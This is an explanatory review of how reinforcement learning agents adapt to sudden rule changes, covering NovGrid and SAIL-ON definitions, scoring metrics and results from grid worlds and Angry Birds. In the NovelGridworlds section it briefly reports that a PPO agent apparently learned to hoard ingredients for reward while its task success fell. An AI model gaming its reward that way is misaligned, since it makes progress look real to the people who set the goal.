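# Novelty adaptation in sequential decision making, and why it lags in-distribution performance

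## What counts as novelty for an agent that acts step by step?

Novelty adaptation is an artificial agent's ability to regain its performance after its environment changes suddenly in a way that neither its training nor its designers prepared it for. An agent is any system that observes an environment, acts in it step by step, and succeeds or fails depending on the outcome, such as a game-playing program, a robot, or a language model that operates a computer. Researchers call this kind of acting sequential decision making because each action changes the situation in which the agent chooses the next one.

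Many of these agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The usual methods assume that the environment will work the same way after training as it did during training, which is often false outside the laboratory. Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, describes an unmanned underwater vehicle built for shallow coastal water. In a new region, it may encounter unfamiliar kelp that fouls its propellers, distorted sonar reflections, or a volcanic vent whose chemistry degrades its batteries. A fully autonomous vehicle would have to recognise that its expertise no longer fits and revise it fast enough to continue the mission.

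### A locked door and two keys

DoorKey, a much smaller world, is enough to define the terms exactly. It is a task in MiniGrid, a collection of two-dimensional grid worlds that researchers use as low-compute test environments. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (2026) still used DoorKey as a test task. A wall with a locked door divides the grid into two rooms. The agent starts in the room with the key and must pick it up, unlock the door and walk to a goal square on the other side. It has six actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, and toggle, which opens doors.

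The agent gets no reward for picking up the key or unlocking the door (*The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). It is rewarded only for reaching the goal, and the reward shrinks with each step taken: 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed). *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) calculates this reward for an 8×8 grid with a limit of 640 steps, where the agent gets 0.9747 for the direct path of 18 steps and 0.9606 for a detour of 28 steps.

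The standard mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has four parts, M = ⟨S, A, R, P⟩:

- S is the set of states. In DoorKey a state records where the agent stands and faces, where the key is, and whether the door is open.
- A is the set of actions.
- R is the reward function, which assigns a number to a state and an action.
- P is the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the chosen action. That the right key opens the door is a fact about P.

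A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The return is the sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + … An optimal policy has the highest expected return. In DoorKey, it takes the shortest route that includes picking up the key.

The MDP formalism makes three assumptions: the agent sees the whole state, the next state depends only on the present state and action, and the functions P and R stay the same over time. DoorKey does not fully satisfy the first two. The agent sees only a 7×7 patch of cells in front of it, according to *Subgoal-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024), and *Topological Experience Replay* (2022) replaces the default reward because that reward depends on history the state does not record. Reinforcement learning still works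 fairly well under both conditions, but novelty breaks the third assumption, called stationarity.

MiniGrid can generate a new layout for every episode. An agent trained on many layouts and tested on another from the same generator faces a grid it has never seen, but under rules it knows well. Its score on that test measures in-distribution performance, meaning performance in environments drawn from the training distribution.

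*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) extends MiniGrid by switching the rules at a chosen episode. In its leading example, the grid contains a yellow key and a blue key, and the yellow key opens the door throughout training. Then, between episodes and without warning, the yellow key stops working and the blue key opens the door instead. The grid looks the same as before, so a trained agent fetches the yellow key, carries it to the door and toggles, but the door stays shut. If the agent has no other behaviour to fall back on, it runs out of steps and scores zero.

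### From one decision process to another

*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) gives the definition that most closely fits an agent that acts step by step. It defines a novelty as a "sudden, unanticipatable, previously unseen change in an interactive environment" that transforms a source environment into a target environment. Formally, the novelty is the transformation from the MDP before the change, M, to the MDP after it, M′. "Unanticipatable" rules out changes that the agent could have forecast, such as nightfall, and "sudden" rules out slow drift.

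Balloch then splits each MDP into a domain and a task. The domain consists of the states, the actions and the transition function, {S, A, P}. The task consists of the reward function and the set of optimal solutions, {R, Π*}. The optimal solutions follow from the rest of the MDP, but listing them separately lets us sort changes by whether they alter what the agent should do. The swap of keys leaves S, A and R the same. It changes P, because toggling the door while holding the yellow key now has a different result, and this changes Π*, because every best route now passes by the blue key. The domain and the task have therefore both changed, although the goal and the reward for reaching it have not. Repainting the walls would change only the domain, while moving the reward to a different square would change only the task. Balloch's experiments deal only with changes to both.

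The linking transformation matters because it guarantees that the two worlds have something in common. Walls still block the way, and keys still have to be picked up before they can be used. *Assessing Learned Representations under Open-World Novelty* (Clary, 2023) describes the same idea in causal terms. It defines a novelty as an intervention that replaces some value or set in a causal model of the original world and leaves the rest unchanged. This raises the question of which cause-and-effect relations learned before the change still hold after it. The paper is a research plan and reports no answers, but the question is worth asking because an agent that could tell which relations still hold would have very little to relearn in DoorKey.

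### Sorting changes by kind

Balloch and colleagues classify novelties along three dimensions. The first is whether the change affects objects, such as doors, keys and lava, or actions, meaning the conditions under which the agent's actions work and the effects they have. The second is whether the change is unary, involving a property of a single thing (a door is locked), or relational, involving how things relate to each other (this key fits that door). The third is how the change affects the best solution. A barrier makes it longer, a shortcut makes it shorter, and a delta changes its content but not its length. NovGrid includes at least one ready-made example of every combination.

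| | Barrier | Delta | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object, unary | An unlocked door becomes locked | The goal moves to another square | A locked door becomes unlocked |
| Object, relational | The door needs two keys instead of one | The blue key opens the door instead of the yellow | Lava becomes harmless |
| Action, unary | Picking something up takes two commands instead of one | The agent can handle only blue objects instead of only yellow ones | The agent can pick things up from two squares away |
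| Action, relational | Chosen actions no longer always take effect | Carrying an item changes how fast the agent moves | One forward command covers two squares |

Some of the placements are debatable. Moving the goal may change the length of the best route, depending on where it goes, and a rule that makes an agent faster when empty-handed and slower when carrying something will shorten some trips and lengthen others. Still, only the third dimension captures whether the old policy gives any sign of trouble. After a barrier or a delta, the trained behaviour usually fails, and the missing reward signals a problem. After a shortcut, the old behaviour still works, so an agent that has learned to fetch a key for a locked door can keep fetching it after the door is unlocked, with no drop in its score.

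The classification also treats everything except the agent's decision-making as part of the environment, including its body and sensors, so a damaged wheel counts as a novelty in the environment. The number of actions, the size and shape of the observations, and the agent's mission must all stay fixed. Balloch and colleagues exclude changed goals because they consider them a matter for continual and multitask learning.

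The other widely used classification is broader on these points. It comes from SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a programme that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2019 to 2023. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) gives the final version, which has eight types of novelty, and illustrates each with an example from chess.

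| Category | Type | What is new | Example from chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single entities | Objects | Things without a will of their own | The board has more columns |
| | Agents | Entities with a will of their own | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| | Actions | The behaviour of outside agents | The opponent takes more time per move |
| Multiple entities | Relations | Static relationships between entities | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
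| | Interactions | Behaviour that affects several entities | Capturing a piece also costs the agent one of its own |
| Complex phenomena | Environment | Elements independent of any particular entity | Every three turns all pieces move forward one square |
| | Goals | The objectives of outside agents | To win, a player must capture one piece of each type |
| | Events | Series of changes that no agent directly wills | Captured pieces re-enter the game after a delay |

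A wider board changes the size of the observation, which NovGrid does not allow, and a new winning condition changes the mission. "Action" in NovGrid refers to what the agent's own commands do, while in SAIL-ON it refers to what others do. The swapped keys would presumably fall under relations in the SAIL-ON scheme, though one could argue for interactions.

Neither scheme ranks novelties by difficulty. An earlier SAIL-ON list tentatively ordered nine types by difficulty, and Langley drew testable guesses from it, such as that agents would recover more easily from new categories and attributes of objects than from new interactions and capabilities. Langley also guessed that a global change, such as thicker water everywhere, would hurt performance more than a local one but be easier to recover from, because every action would yield evidence about it. Holder and colleagues report that by the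 end of the programme there was still no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance, and that difficulty depends heavily on the agent.

### Novel to whom, and for what?

In *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2021), Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues raise a more basic objection to lists of novelty types. They argue that any theory that generates novelties from a stock of worlds and transformations must be incomplete, because whatever it can enumerate is by definition a closed world, while an open world contains changes that nobody listed. They therefore offer a test for whether a situation is novel, without specifying how it arose. The objection is sound, but anyone who wants to run an experiment must still generate some changes, and Boult and colleagues accept that a generative model can be consistent with their framework.

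Their test uses a record E of the world states the agent has been through, a measure D of how dissimilar two states are for the purposes of the task, and a threshold δ. A state w′ is a world novelty if its distance from the nearest state in the record, the minimum of D(w, w′) over all w in E, exceeds δ. The evaluator keeps this record, which is not the agent's memory, so in general only an oracle with full access can apply the test. Observation novelty is defined by the same comparison, applied to what reaches the agent through its sensors. Agent novelty occurs when the agent cannot match the observation to any of its internal states, or assigns it to a special state reserved for the unfamiliar.

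The choice of D affects what counts as novel. If D compares single images of the DoorKey grid, the world with swapped keys is identical to the old one and contains no observation novelty. If D compares the outcomes of taking the same action in the same state, as Boult and colleagues do in their own example, the difference appears as soon as the agent tries the yellow key. A plain reinforcement learning agent has no internal state that represents novelty, so for that agent the change would be what Boult and colleagues call an ignored novelty.

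Their example is CartPole, a simulation in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They built a near-optimal agent that looks one step ahead by simulating each push, then changed the physics of the environment while the agent's simulation kept the original values. Within reasonable limits, changing gravity or the pushing force did not reduce the agent's performance. Larger changes to the pushing force made its predictions less accurate, but it still chose the right pushes. A steady sideways force on the cart did reduce performance, and more so the larger the force, because it changes which push is correct.

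Wrong predictions are thus separate from bad outcomes, which Boult and colleagues measure by regret: the loss from the action taken minus the loss from the best action. They call a novelty with hardly any regret a managed novelty. They also distinguish three versions of regret. World regret requires full knowledge of the world, observation regret is based on the best agent given the observed data, and agent regret is the particular agent's own, which can be higher than observation regret if that agent is suboptimal. When world regret and observation regret differ significantly, they call the novelty a nuisance novelty. An invisible pendulum that hangs above the pole and sometimes hits it could be one. A DoorKey equivalent would be a door that accepts only one of the two keys, chosen at random in each episode, with no visible mark to show which. An agent that walks to the yellow key has acted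 reasonably given what it can observe, but half the time an observer with full knowledge would have chosen the other key. Such cases make any score hard to interpret, so Boult and colleagues want evaluators to avoid them or allow for them.

The term's meaning has since changed. Balloch uses "nuisance novelty" for a change that leaves the optimal solution the same, such as the repainted walls. This is closer to what Boult and colleagues call managed. Balloch worries about such changes because a method that reacts to every difference in the environment will be disrupted by differences that do not matter.

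In both vocabularies, novelty is relative to an agent and a task. It depends on the agent because the record E belongs to one agent's history. If the agent had trained from the start on grids where sometimes one key worked and sometimes the other, the swap would not be new to it. A world state may also stop being novel once the agent has experienced it. Novelty depends on the task too. Langley remarks that a change in the colour of the landscape may make no difference to a vehicle that collects objects; it could be ruinous for one that navigates by colour. The question of whether a system handles "novelty" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the agent's history and the task.

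### Withstanding a change and learning from it

After a change, a robust agent keeps its performance without having to learn anything new, while an adaptive agent changes its behaviour until its performance returns. The CartPole agent was robust to a change in gravity. In DoorKey, a policy of trying every key at the door until one works would be robust to the swap, though the agent would walk farther. It would still try the yellow key first in every later episode, whereas an adapted agent would go straight to the blue one.

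Robustness is the simpler approach, since training an agent on more varied situations is often enough to produce some of it. Balloch argues against relying on it because, in a complex environment, making an agent robust enough to need no adaptation may take an intractable amount of data, time and computing power. Adaptation does not require guessing the type of change in advance, but the agent performs badly while it learns, and a neural network may lose old skills as it learns new ones (catastrophic forgetting). In the SAIL-ON trials, some agents with no means of adapting still performed well because their approach did not depend on the details that had changed. A steady score after a novelty therefore does not prove that an agent adapted. In practice, good agents may need some robustness and some ability to adapt.

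Detection and characterisation are separate abilities. In DoorKey, an agent detects the novelty when it registers that the door should have opened but did not, and characterises it when it works out that the blue key now opens the door instead of the yellow one. Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues (2021), in *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds*, treat both as steps an agent must take to accommodate a novelty, especially when it can no longer complete the task without using what is new. Langley's design also separates them, with one component to pursue the task, a second to monitor for broken expectations, a third to diagnose the fault, and a fourth to repair the piece of knowledge responsible. Detection here has a narrower target than outlier rejection, which treats unusual data as aberrations from a distribution that is still correct, whereas a novelty changes the distribution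 itself.

Balloch disputes that the earlier steps are necessary. An agent that keeps learning by trial and error can gradually switch from the yellow key to the blue one without ever representing that the world has changed. SAIL-ON gives this view some support. Holder and colleagues report that performance after a novelty did not directly depend on accurate detection, and that the ability to characterise novelties did not significantly improve adaptation. But it would be rash to conclude that diagnosis is useless. They give no figures for either point, and in the programme's last phase agents had to describe novelties in the terms of the common hierarchy, where labelling a change "relations" or "events" is less obviously useful than knowing which key to pick up.

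### Neighbouring problems

Several established research fields also study agents in environments that differ from the ones they were trained in. These fields differ from novelty adaptation mostly in how much anyone knows in advance about the new environment and how much time the agent gets to learn in it.

In zero-shot generalisation, the agent must act in an unseen environment with no time to learn, so only robustness can help. If the yellow key has stopped working, a zero-shot test records the failure and ends, whereas a test of adaptation continues and gives the agent time to learn from the failure.

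Transfer learning reuses what a model learned on one problem to speed up learning on another, and Balloch and colleagues regard it as the field closest to novelty adaptation. But in most transfer learning work, the researchers know the target task or have access to it beforehand, or they let the model fine-tune before its performance counts, or both. The agent in front of the locked door gets neither kind of preparation. It discovers the new task by failing at it, and every failed attempt counts toward its score. Novelty adaptation does guarantee that a single transformation connects the old world to the new, which transfer learning does not require of its source and target.

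Meta-learning trains an agent on many tasks so that it learns the next one quickly. The agent usually has little time to adapt to the new task, as it does after a novelty, but much is known in advance, because the designer chooses the family of tasks and the agent practices switching between them during training. If that family includes swapped keys, the swap is in-distribution, and it is easier to handle than a change from outside the family.

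Continual learning presents tasks in sequence, usually with known boundaries between them, and tests the agent on the current task and all earlier ones. In novelty adaptation, the agent isn't told when the world changes, and it is scored only on the world as it is now. A continual learner would have to stay competent with the yellow key in case it was tested again, while an agent adapting to novelty could forget the key without hurting its score unless the world changed back. Langley does expect changes to recur.

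The definitions disagree on how quickly an agent must learn. Langley requires it to learn from limited experience. Holder and colleagues do too, and they exclude cases where an agent can retrain from scratch or where developers collect data from a fleet of cars and ship an update. By that standard, a reinforcement learning agent that needs millions of attempts to find the blue key has not solved the problem. Balloch, who works with reinforcement learning, treats speed as something to improve and sets no limit on learning time, so the same agent would count as a slow adapter under Balloch's definition.

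## How is adaptation to novelty measured?

An agent's score after a change is a poor measure of adaptation on its own. A robust agent may score well without learning anything, and the change may make the task nearly impossible, so that even an agent that adapts well scores badly. Researchers therefore compare scores before and after the change, early and late in the changed environment, and between agents. The SAIL-ON programme did this in short trials against a baseline agent, while NovGrid researchers track an agent's learning curve over hundreds of thousands of steps.

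### The SAIL-ON trial

DARPA's *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019) announced the programme. In it, programme manager Ted Senator asked how a chess program would cope if the rules changed mid-game, for instance if the aim became to capture all the opponent's pawns. A shortage of data partly motivated the programme. Self-driving cars had learned from tens of millions of miles on roads with known rules, but Senator thought it impractical to collect similar data for military vehicles that travel off-road in hostile places.

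Holder and colleagues report that DARPA selected ten teams to design agents and six to evaluate them. The evaluators built novelty generators for interactive tasks, including Angry Birds, CartPole, Minecraft, Monopoly and the shooting game ViZDoom, and for perceptual tasks such as recognising images. There were three major evaluations, each with more types of novelty and more domains than the one before. By the end, every agent had to handle all eight types of novelty in three domains and a separate military one.

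A firewall kept the designers from learning what the novelties were or how the evaluators generated them. In earlier research, the people who built an agent had often chosen the changes to test it on. A designer who knows that a blue key will replace the yellow one will almost inevitably build an agent that copes with new keys, so the test measures the designer's foresight. The requirement to work in several domains served the same purpose, since tuning an agent to the physics of Angry Birds does not help it play Monopoly. Secrecy makes the results difficult for peer reviewers to verify, but Holder and colleagues consider it essential.

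Pinto, Renz and colleagues, in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, describe a trial in detail:

1. The agent trains on ordinary instances of the task, such as unmodified Angry Birds levels. So does a baseline agent, a state-of-the-art system with no machinery for handling novelty.
2. The trial opens with more ordinary instances. The agent attempts each one once, in a fixed order, without knowing how many there are.
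3. At a point hidden from the agent, the evaluators switch to instances that contain the novelty, which persists until the end of the trial.
4. For every instance, the evaluators record the agent's score and its estimate of the probability that the world has changed. An estimate above a threshold, which the agent also reports, counts as a detection.
5. The evaluators reset the agent, so that nothing it learned carries over, and begin another trial.

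Their own experiment tested two agents on 18 novelties in Angry Birds, with 50 trials per novelty. Each trial had 10 to 20 ordinary levels followed by 100 altered ones. Varying the switch point and keeping it undisclosed matters because designers who knew the range could build an agent that always announced a change at the 21st level, which would be right in every trial and never more than ten levels late.

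DARPA SAIL-ON's *Program Metrics*, part of the programme's software documentation, also lists two test conditions, "system detection" and "given detection". The names suggest that under given detection the evaluators tell the agent about the change, which would let them measure its ability to adapt separately from its ability to notice the change.

### Scoring detection

A trial is correctly detected if the agent raises no alarm before the change and at least one after it. SAIL-ON reports the share of correctly detected trials (CDT), the share of trials with at least one alarm before the change (FP), and the average number of altered instances that pass before the agent detects the novelty (FN-CDT).

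Ordinary accuracy is simple, but it depends on the ratio of ordinary to altered levels. In a trial with 10 ordinary and 100 altered levels, an agent that declares every level novel is right 91% of the time. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the two kinds of level, gives 0.5 both to that agent and to one that never raises an alarm. Pinto and colleagues argue that both should score zero. In their experiment, one agent scored 0.52 in balanced accuracy on a novelty that it did not correctly detect in any trial. The other agent also scored 0.52 on a different novelty, although it correctly detected that one in 54% of trials and never raised a false alarm.

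The delay in those successful trials averaged 53 levels, so the agent played half of the altered levels before detecting the change. Delay is only meaningful alongside the share of correctly detected trials, because the average excludes every trial in which the agent missed the change. An agent that detects only obvious changes could therefore have a very short average delay.

### Scoring the reaction

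SAIL-ON's two main measures of adaptation both compare the tested agent with the baseline. Write P for average task performance, such as the share of games won, α for the tested agent and β for the baseline. Novelty reaction performance (NRP) divides the agent's performance after the change by the baseline's performance before it:

NRP = P(α, post) ÷ P(β, pre)

Performance task improvement (PTI) is the agent's share of the two agents' combined performance after the change:

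PTI = P(α, post) ÷ [P(α, post) + P(β, post)]

Suppose the baseline wins 80% of games before a change and 30% after it, while the tested agent wins 60% after it. NRP is 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75, so the tested agent wins three-quarters as often as the baseline did before the change. PTI is 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.30) = 0.67, where 0.5 would mean that the two agents did equally well after the change. If the baseline had also won 60% after the change, PTI would fall to 0.5 because the tested agent's mechanisms for handling novelty gave it no advantage, but NRP would stay at 0.75.

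| | Baseline before | Baseline after | Tested agent after | NRP | PTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The change hurts the baseline badly | 80% | 30% | 60% | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| The baseline copes equally well | 80% | 60% | 60% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Both agents almost always lose | 80% | 1% | 2% | 0.025 | 0.67 |

NRP thus doesn't account for how an agent without adaptation would have fared, or for how well any agent could do in the new world. Pinto and colleagues call a novelty a hazard if even the best agents must score lower than the baseline did before, and a bonus if they can score higher. A perfect adapter therefore gets a poor NRP after a hazard, and an agent that has learned nothing may get a good one after a bonus. For one hazard in Angry Birds, their figures imply that an agent earned roughly a seventh of the baseline's old score, which is a poor NRP, but that by the end of the trials it was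 earning nearly three times the baseline's score at that point.

PTI corrects for this by comparing both agents in the same altered world, but it doesn't measure the absolute level of performance, as the last row of the table shows. It also depends on the choice of baseline agent. Angry Birds has no clear best agent, so Pinto and colleagues used the average of three competition entrants, and a different choice would have changed every score.

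Neither formula includes the tested agent's own performance before the change. An agent that won 60% both before and after the change has the same NRP, 0.75, as one that fell from 95% to 60% and so lost more than a third of its performance. An agent that plays better than the baseline will have a PTI above 0.5 even if nothing changes. Holder and colleagues expect the tested agent to be at least as good as the baseline before the change, but none of the eight metrics they list measures this.

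To show change over time, SAIL-ON also calculates NRP over the first 10% of the altered instances, and PTI over the first and last 10%. If PTI rises between the two while the baseline stays flat, the agent has probably learned something. A PTI that is high from the start is harder to interpret. Pinto and colleagues add a measure that divides late performance by the sum of early and late performance, so that 0.5 means no improvement. The agent that did well on the hazard scored 0.50. They conclude that it had adapted, but a robust agent that learned nothing and an agent that adjusted within the first level or two would both produce the same numbers.

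The same abbreviations can stand for different formulas, so comparing published scores requires checking which formula produced each one. Pinto and colleagues add the agent's own performance to the denominator of NRP, which would turn the 0.75 in the example into 0.43. DARPA SAIL-ON calculates NRP over only the last 100 instances and defines late-stage PTI as a plain ratio of agent to baseline performance. With steady win rates of 60% for the agent and 30% for the baseline, that ratio is 2.0 instead of 0.67.

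### Following the learning curve

Reinforcement learning researchers usually plot reward against the number of steps taken, and the NovGrid metrics describe the shape of that curve after a change. Balloch and colleagues define four:

- Resilience measures how well the old policy does in the new world before any learning there.
- One-shot adaptive performance is the agent's performance after one episode in the new world.
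- Adaptive efficiency is the number of steps the agent needs to converge again, so lower is better.
- Asymptotic adaptive performance is the level at which the agent finally settles.

They illustrated these with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on a 6×6 DoorKey grid with two keys. The agent trained for 500,000 steps, or just under 2,000 episodes, before the door switched to opening with the other key. Its resilience was 0.0531, so it kept almost none of its old performance. It scored 0.22 after one episode of learning and levelled off at about 0.8 after about 300,000 more steps, lower than before the swap. At the average episode length during training, 300,000 steps is about 1,200 episodes, whereas the trials in Angry Birds allowed 100 levels. An agent that recovers well in NovGrid could therefore show no recovery in a SAIL-ON trial.

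The definition of resilience changed between the NovGrid paper and Balloch's later thesis. The paper subtracts a random agent's score from the old policy's score in the new world, so a high value is good. The thesis subtracts the old policy's score in the new world from its best score in the old one, so a high value means a large drop. In DoorKey, where a random agent scores zero, an agent that fell from 0.95 to 0.05 would have a resilience of 0.05 by the paper's definition and 0.90 by the thesis's. The thesis's definition is close to the adaptation gap, a measure that suits language-model agents and is calculated as the success rate on a task minus the success rate on the same task in a changed environment.

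For the experiments in the thesis, Balloch fixes the point of recovery at 95% of maximum performance on the new task and adds a combined score, the transfer area under the curve:

Tr-AUC = ½ × (final reward on the old task + average reward on the new task while adapting)

Balloch included performance on the old task in the formula to avoid rewarding agents that never learned that task properly, which may adapt easily because they have less to unlearn. However, different histories can then give the same total. An agent that reached 0.95 before the change and averaged 0.55 afterward scores 0.75, the same as one that held 0.75 throughout.

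Measured adaptation depends heavily on whether runs that never recover are counted. Balloch compared eleven exploration methods, all built on PPO, with ten runs each in the grid worlds. In one test, lava that had been safe to cross began to end the episode. The reported adaptive efficiency covers only runs that converged on both the old task and the new one. RE3, which gives the agent a bonus for visiting varied states, was the fastest method by that measure. An appendix gives the share of runs that recovered, among those that had learned the old task.

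| Method | Steps to recover, converged runs only | Share of runs that recovered | Tr-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE3 | 0.90 million | 20% | 0.68 |
| NoisyNets (adds random noise to the network's weights) | 0.96 million | 80% | 0.84 |
| Plain PPO | 2.56 million | 60% | 0.74 |

RE3's winning average thus comes from at most two runs. A run that fails to recover within the time allowed is slower than any that succeeds, so dropping failed runs removes the worst results and most helps the method that fails most often. Tr-AUC includes these failures, and by that measure RE3 drops from first place to seventh. Balloch names RE3 and NoisyNets as the two consistently good methods, but only NoisyNets fits that description on this novelty. Excluding runs that never learned the old task is easier to defend, since nobody would deploy such an agent.

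Another test made dangerous lava safe, which opened a shorter route. Six of the eleven methods have the same adaptive efficiency on this test, 20,500 steps with no variation between runs. Two of those six, according to Balloch, failed to find the shortcut consistently. The old route probably still earned enough reward to pass the 95% mark at the first check, which would mean that some agents got the best possible score for speed of adaptation without adapting.

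### Why nobody can state a novelty's difficulty in advance

The SAIL-ON teams labelled novelties easy, medium or hard to detect and to accommodate, but the programme found no set of variables that determines difficulty. Doctor, Task and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains*, separate difficulty from complexity. Complexity describes the space of possibilities in a domain, whereas difficulty is the challenge that a particular novelty poses within that space. Existing measures of complexity count states and transitions, for example, or measure how long a description of an agent must be for it to reach a given performance. These may help to predict which domains are demanding overall, but they don't show which changes will make a particular agent fail.

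How difficult a novelty is depends partly on the agent. Doctor and colleagues give the example of an underwater vehicle developed in a simulator where every change in sensor readings meant a real change in the surroundings. In the open sea, noise alone changes the readings, so a system built on that assumption keeps reporting discrepancies and replanning, and the vehicle may freeze or drift off course. The engineers solved the problem by simplifying the sensor data before it reached the planner, which made the sea much less difficult for that vehicle without making it less complex. Doctor and colleagues therefore want any measure of difficulty to combine intrinsic elements, such as the number and variety of objects, with extrinsic ones, such as the agent's skills and planning. Their framework lists what to consider but does not yet produce a number that predicts difficulty.

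Balloch and colleagues suggest measuring the statistical distance between the worlds before and after a change, which the thesis still lists as future work. This distance would help describe novelties but would be a poor guide to their difficulty. Swapping the keys in DoorKey affects only one door but makes the trained agent fail, whereas changing gravity in CartPole affects every step but did not hurt the performance of the agent that Boult and colleagues tested. Difficulty depends on whether the change affects something the policy relies on, which varies between policies.

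In practice, evaluators judge how hard a novelty is by how badly a reference agent does on it, and PTI includes such an agent's performance in the score. Comparisons are therefore fairly safe within a benchmark, where every agent faces the same changes and the same baseline, but not between benchmarks. A higher PTI in Monopoly (0.67) than in Angry Birds (0.60) may reflect a weaker baseline or gentler changes in Monopoly, and an average over many novelties depends on which ones the evaluators included. Running the same agents on both benchmarks would help, though few agents can play both games. Human players could also serve as a common reference. Holder and colleagues describe one benchmark, NovPhy, whose designers tested both people and agents on altered physics in Angry Birds.

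## How much performance is lost, and regained, in tests of sudden change?

Published losses range from none to complete failure, sometimes for the same agent on the same task, depending on what changed. Recovery varies just as widely. Almost all the figures come from games and simulators where an experimenter can switch the rules, and each suits some kinds of change better than others.

### The testbeds

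| Testbed | The agent's task | Examples of changes | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovGrid | Reach a goal square in a small grid | Keys, locks, lava, the effects of actions | Long learning curves |
| NovelGridworlds | Gather materials in a grid and craft a bow or pogo stick | A fence, an axe, shuffled actions | Running planners and learners on the same tasks |
| PolyCraft | Craft a pogo stick in a modified, three-dimensional Minecraft | New objects | Long chains of dependent steps |
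| CartPole | Keep a pole upright on a moving cart | Gravity, pushing force, sideways force | Fine physical control |
| Monopoly | Beat other players | Extra dice, a reordered board | Strategy against opponents |
| Science Birds | Destroy pigs with a slingshot, as in Angry Birds | Inverted gravity, a fan, magnetic blocks | Physical reasoning |
| Military simulator | Destroy a ground target without losing aircraft | Longer-range missiles, severe weather | Noise, and several aircraft acting at once |

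SAIL-ON also used ViZDoom. Holder and colleagues give no scores from the programme, so readers can check their lessons only against results that individual teams published, and those results are uneven in coverage. Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) note in *NovPhy* that the published agent results for the Minecraft testbed covered only new objects, the first of the eight SAIL-ON types.

*NovelGym* (2024), a later testbed for agents that combine planning with learning, keeps the same basic design. It measures performance right after the change and again after the agent has had time to adapt.

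### A crafting task with new rules

In *NovelGridworlds* (2021), Goel, Tatiya and colleagues trained a PPO agent to collect three sticks and three strings on a 10×10 grid and craft a bow. After 1.8 million steps, the agent succeeded in 92% of tests. They then changed the rules and trained it for about two million more steps.

| Change | Success after further training |
|---|---|
| The effects of the actions are shuffled | 80% |
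| Breaking an object yields two units instead of one | 29% |
| Going near the outer wall kills the agent | 0% |

Success fell by more than 60 percentage points, even though the double yield made the task easier. The agent's total reward rose over the same period, so it would have seemed to adapt well if judged by reward alone. It earned 10 points for each ingredient collected and 50 for finishing the bow, and Goel and colleagues therefore suspect that it learned to hoard ingredients.

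The 80% for shuffled actions is also misleading. Its standard deviation is 40 points, exactly what ten runs would give if eight always succeeded and two always failed. The agent had only five actions, and some random shuffles may have swapped just two of them. When a shuffle changed every action, reward dropped sharply and recovered after about 200,000 steps. With the deadly wall, the agent never recovered, but Goel and colleagues give no score for the best possible agent, so it is unclear how much of the loss was avoidable.

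They also tested a planner, an agent that works out a sequence of actions from an explicit description of what each action does. It faced different changes from the PPO agent, so their results cannot be compared. The planner completed every task, though its costs rose by 16% to 82% when a fence blocked its way. When an axe appeared that doubled the yield from breaking things, its costs changed by at most 2%, and in some episodes it never used the axe.

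### People and agents in Angry Birds

NovPhy gives the clearest comparison between agents and people. Gamage and colleagues took five physical situations in Science Birds: hitting a target with a single force, hitting it with several forces, and making objects roll, fall or slide onto it. They combined each situation with eight changes, one for each SAIL-ON type. In all 40 combinations, the altered levels need a different solution from the ordinary ones, and a player can't avoid the change and still solve them.

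The 47 human volunteers were 20 to 35 years old and had little or no experience with the game. Each played ten trials, and each trial had one to four ordinary levels followed by four altered ones. The agents played 40 trials per combination, each with up to 40 ordinary levels followed by 40 altered ones.

Gamage and colleagues tested eleven agents. Datalab, Eagle's Wing and Pig Shooter came from an Angry Birds competition and follow hand-written rules. A fourth agent shot at random. Six more were versions of two deep reinforcement learning networks, one of them a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each possible shot. Each network had three versions: frozen after training, still learning, and combined with NAPPING, a component designed for rapid adaptation. The last agent, Naive Adapt, shoots at pigs until the world changes, then searches for a combination of target, trajectory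 and delay that works. The evaluators told the seven learning agents when the change happened.

The table gives the percentage of altered levels passed late in the trial, meaning the last two of four for people and the last 20 of 40 for agents. The bottom row is the unweighted mean.

| Change | People | DQN, frozen | DQN, still learning | DQN with NAPPING | Eagle's Wing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
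| A pig or block has a new colour | 95 | 65 | 66 | 79 | 40 |
| A fan blows objects sideways | 85 | 6 | 21 | 73 | 5 |
| An existing updraft gets stronger | 78 | 7 | 13 | 56 | 8 |
| Round wooden blocks become magnetic | 69 | 10 | 24 | 75 | 30 |
| The slingshot moves to the other side | 97 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gravity is inverted | 92 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The updraft becomes a downdraft | 78 | 7 | 9 | 45 | 9 |
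| A storm starts after the first bird | 76 | 27 | 21 | 21 | 12 |
| Mean | 84 | 15 | 19 | 44 | 13 |

The other network did about as well, averaging 13% when it was frozen, 16% when it kept learning and 44% with NAPPING. Naive Adapt averaged 18%, Datalab 10%, the random agent 2% and Pig Shooter 1%.

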